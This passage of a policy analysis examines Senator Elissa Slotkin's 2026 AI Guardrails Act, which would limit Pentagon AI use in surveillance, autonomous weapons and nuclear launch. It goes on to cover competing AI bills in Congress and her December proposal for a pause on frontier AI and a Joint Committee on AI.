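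These laws still leave the gap that Amodei described. The 1978 act mainly regulates wiretapping and other ways the government collects communications itself, but a data broker can sell an agency millions of existing location records. The Privacy Act was written for government files on identified people and does not require an individual reason for each AI search of purchased data. Slotkin's surveillance limit would add such a requirement, so she is right that the law is behind on this subject.

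Weapons are a harder case. The law of war bans attacking civilians and using weapons that cannot distinguish them from fighters, and these rules apply to AI weapons too. But they mostly concern the effects of an attack, so a sufficiently accurate autonomous weapon could obey them even if no person chose the target. Whether the law has a gap depends on why human judgment matters. If it matters only because people make fewer mistakes, existing law plus good testing might be enough. If morality or accountability requires a person to make the decision to kill, the only current protection for that principle is the department's directive, which the department can change.

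A ban on nuclear launch by AI would change the least in practice, since the Defense Department has shown no public interest in giving up human control. It would also have little downside, and it would turn a statement of what should happen into a rule.

Slotkin sees value in banning things that are already illegal. She told ChinaTalk that troops who seized ballots would be breaking the law "anyways", but she still wanted Congress to bar spending on such seizures. The nominations hearing on 26 February suggests that a ban like this can help only so much. A statute already covers troops at polling places, which gave Senator Elizabeth Warren something specific to ask Mark Ditlevson, the homeland defense nominee. She asked whether it would be appropriate to station troops next to polling places. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, he said he knew of the statute but called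 her question speculative and would not answer yes or no.

### Would early limits help China?

Another objection is that the United States should not restrict a technology while competing with China to develop it. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, made this case in February in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), published by his office. He wrote that no amount of regulation would stop AI development and that slowing innovation would let China write "the rules for the next century". He was responding to a proposed moratorium on data centers, not to limits on the military.

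Slotkin agrees with much of this. She told ChinaTalk that the problem was the Pentagon's "really big bureaucratic systems", which made it take years longer than China to adopt new technology, and not American innovation. The White House made a similar complaint about the House defense bill. Her criticism is in tension with her praise in the same interview for the "unbelievably rigorous testing" in the Senate bill, since testing takes time. Her answer was that AI needs at least as much testing as any other new weapon.

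S. 4113 would probably slow the military very little. The nuclear ban affects nothing the department is known to be building, and the weapons limit mostly repeats the department's own standard. The surveillance limit could delay some counterintelligence work inside the United States, which matters when the suspect is a Chinese spy, but it would not affect weapons the military might need in a war over Taiwan. The objection is stronger against the Senate defense bill's long list of duties, and much stronger against a pause on AI development.

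Early laws also risk fitting the technology badly once it develops. Slotkin's comparison with 1988 illustrates this. Congress had already passed a law on the privacy of electronic messages, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Because storage was expensive and people rarely left messages on a company's computers for long, the act let the government obtain email more than 180 days old without a warrant. This rule made no sense once people used webmail, but Congress left it in place, and a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant anyway.

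A broad standard such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" stays applicable longer than a detailed rule like this one, but it restrains the department less. Firm limits would need regular updating by a Congress that Slotkin describes as barely functioning. She has not fully resolved this tradeoff.

In some respects, Congress is also too late to set limits in advance. When Slotkin introduced S. 4113, the military was already using Maven with Claude to generate possible targets in the war with Iran, according to The Independent. The bill does not limit that use.

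Waiting to set limits also costs time and money. Slotkin told NBC News that the Pentagon would spend the next year and "God knows how many millions of dollars" removing Anthropic's technology from classified systems, though a law would probably have settled only part of the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

### Who is to blame?

Slotkin's March claim that both parties were at fault is well supported. Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers when the national security commission reported in March 2021, and kept control until January 2023. They passed no ban on nuclear launch by AI, although the commission had given them a simple recommendation to start from. Republicans then held the House while the Markey-Lieu bill sat in committee. Slotkin was a House member throughout this period, so her criticism of Congress applies to her too.

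Presidents filled some of the gap. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described that month's federal technology agenda as centered on executive action, even though Congress was busy at the end of the year. But a president can undo executive action quickly, as Trump did in June when he rescinded his predecessor's rules on AI in national security.

By December, Slotkin had become more partisan in assigning blame. "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," she told TIME magazine in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). This is less accurate than her remark at the hearing. In 2025, the Republican-led Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Republicans on her committee also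 approved the AI limits she had celebrated in June. Her claim is more accurate if she meant the development of the most advanced AI, which Congress had not restricted.

### Why start with the Pentagon?

Congress has good reasons to begin with defense. Mistakes with weapons can kill people, and a mistake with nuclear weapons could kill millions. Congress also has clearer authority over a department it created and funds than over private companies, so it can tell the Pentagon what to do without first settling how to regulate a whole industry.

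Legislative convenience was probably just as important. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026), published six days before Slotkin introduced her bill, reported that Senate Democrats saw the year's NDAA as the right place for limits on AI. Civilian AI has no comparable yearly bill. The Anthropic dispute had also given Democrats a rare chance to win Republican support. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, called the administration's treatment of the company "sophomoric".

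The argument is weakest on surveillance. S. 4113 leaves out the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, which do much of the government's monitoring inside the United States. The Pentagon already had more rules on AI than most of the economy, so civilian AI may be the better choice if the aim is to start where the law is furthest behind.

### Other AI bills in the fall of 2026

Congress made little progress on civilian AI in the same period. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The House was preparing to vote on protecting residents from data center costs, but St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, expected no vote on AI regulation soon. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds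 us all’* (2026) called an electricity-cost measure "relatively toothless" and the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the midterm elections.

Senator Bernie Sanders made the boldest proposal, a bill unveiled on 23 September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Scripps News). An earlier bill would have halted data center construction. Its supporters argued in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) that AI companies' own leaders had called for regulation. They cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too.

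S. 4113 is more modest than these bills, since it would not slow the development of AI or directly affect any company. That is probably one reason a Republican-led committee was willing to adopt versions of its limits, while the bills on civilian AI did not advance.

### Slotkin's plan in December

On 7 December Slotkin announced a much larger plan. For the first time, she called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China, Popli reported. *Slotkin Rolls Out AI Plan for Critical AI Oversight* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) said the plan would also create an oversight structure and an "AI Bill of Rights" and set out duties for companies and the government. Michigan public radio's summary, *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* (McNamara, 2026), also mentions an oversight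 agency.

Her reasons were the economy, the future of work and national security. In her newsletter *Now is the moment for action*, Slotkin (2026) said that Americans needed real guardrails now, "Not in a year or two". Her position in June was less urgent. Asked then what Democrats should do if they won a chamber, she said they should start with finished bipartisan bills on subjects such as housing, deepfakes and internet safety, then turn to oversight of the administration.

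The plan also changed where she wanted to start, which in March had been the Pentagon. In a post on 7 December, Slotkin (2026) wrote that "the first step" was for Washington to organize itself by creating a Joint Committee on AI, with members from both parties and both chambers. It would have "full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry, as Congress had done with nuclear energy in the 1940s.

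Her model was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from either chamber could belong to the same party. It had sole responsibility for legislation on atomic energy and could send bills to the full House and Senate, which joint committees normally cannot do. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of the technology, had to keep it "fully and currently informed". A similar committee on AI could write one bill for both chambers instead of leaving a dozen committees to write their own.

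The joint committee is an imperfect precedent. Critics thought it had grown too close to the nuclear industry and the agency it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. The government controlled nuclear technology almost completely in 1946, while private companies develop most AI. Slotkin noted this difference in June, when she contrasted today's private innovation with the government's work at Los Alamos.

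Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed a weaker committee than Slotkin's. It would have subpoena power and hold hearings on subjects from national security to jobs, but it would only recommend legislation, according to his office. Congress could create it more easily because existing committees would keep control over bills. Slotkin's version would require their chairs to give up some power. If her committee covered military AI, as the atomic energy committee covered nuclear weapons, the Armed Services Committees would lose some of their authority over the limits she had spent the year trying to pass.

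The AI Guardrails Act does not seem to have featured prominently in the announcement. The Act and the proposed pause on new models are compatible, since a pause would not stop the Pentagon from misusing the models it already has. But a pause is harder to reconcile with Slotkin's statement in March that the United States "must win the AI race against China". Her proposed halt to chip sales partly resolves this tension because it would slow China down too, but China already has its own chips and would not be bound by an American pause.

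The first reactions were mostly to the general idea of a pause. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, said in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) that it was unclear whether the federal government had a legal mechanism to mandate an industry-wide pause. She expected narrower measures such as product liability and tighter export controls. Congress could pass a bill creating a mechanism for such a pause, but Trump could veto it.

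Newsweek also quoted Dario Amodei, who was not responding to Slotkin, as saying he would be open to a verifiable, "truly global" pause that included China, though he thought it unlikely. Instead, he favored strong regulation that would slow development in democracies, along with chip controls and better security to hold China back. Representative Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, objected that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. His explanation for Congress's slowness is more pessimistic than Slotkin's, because a new committee would not remove the industry's money from politics.

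Public opinion is unlikely to be the obstacle. Newsweek cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. Newsweek also reported that Democrats were preparing to take over both chambers in January. That would give Slotkin's party control of the agenda, but not the 60 votes it would need in the Senate.

Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran are trying a more cautious approach in the House by starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Whitesides rejected the "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI. Beyer had already worked with a Republican on the House bill on autonomous weapons, so the group has some experience with the subject. But a caucus is an informal group that cannot send bills to the floor, so its members would still have to persuade the committees that can.
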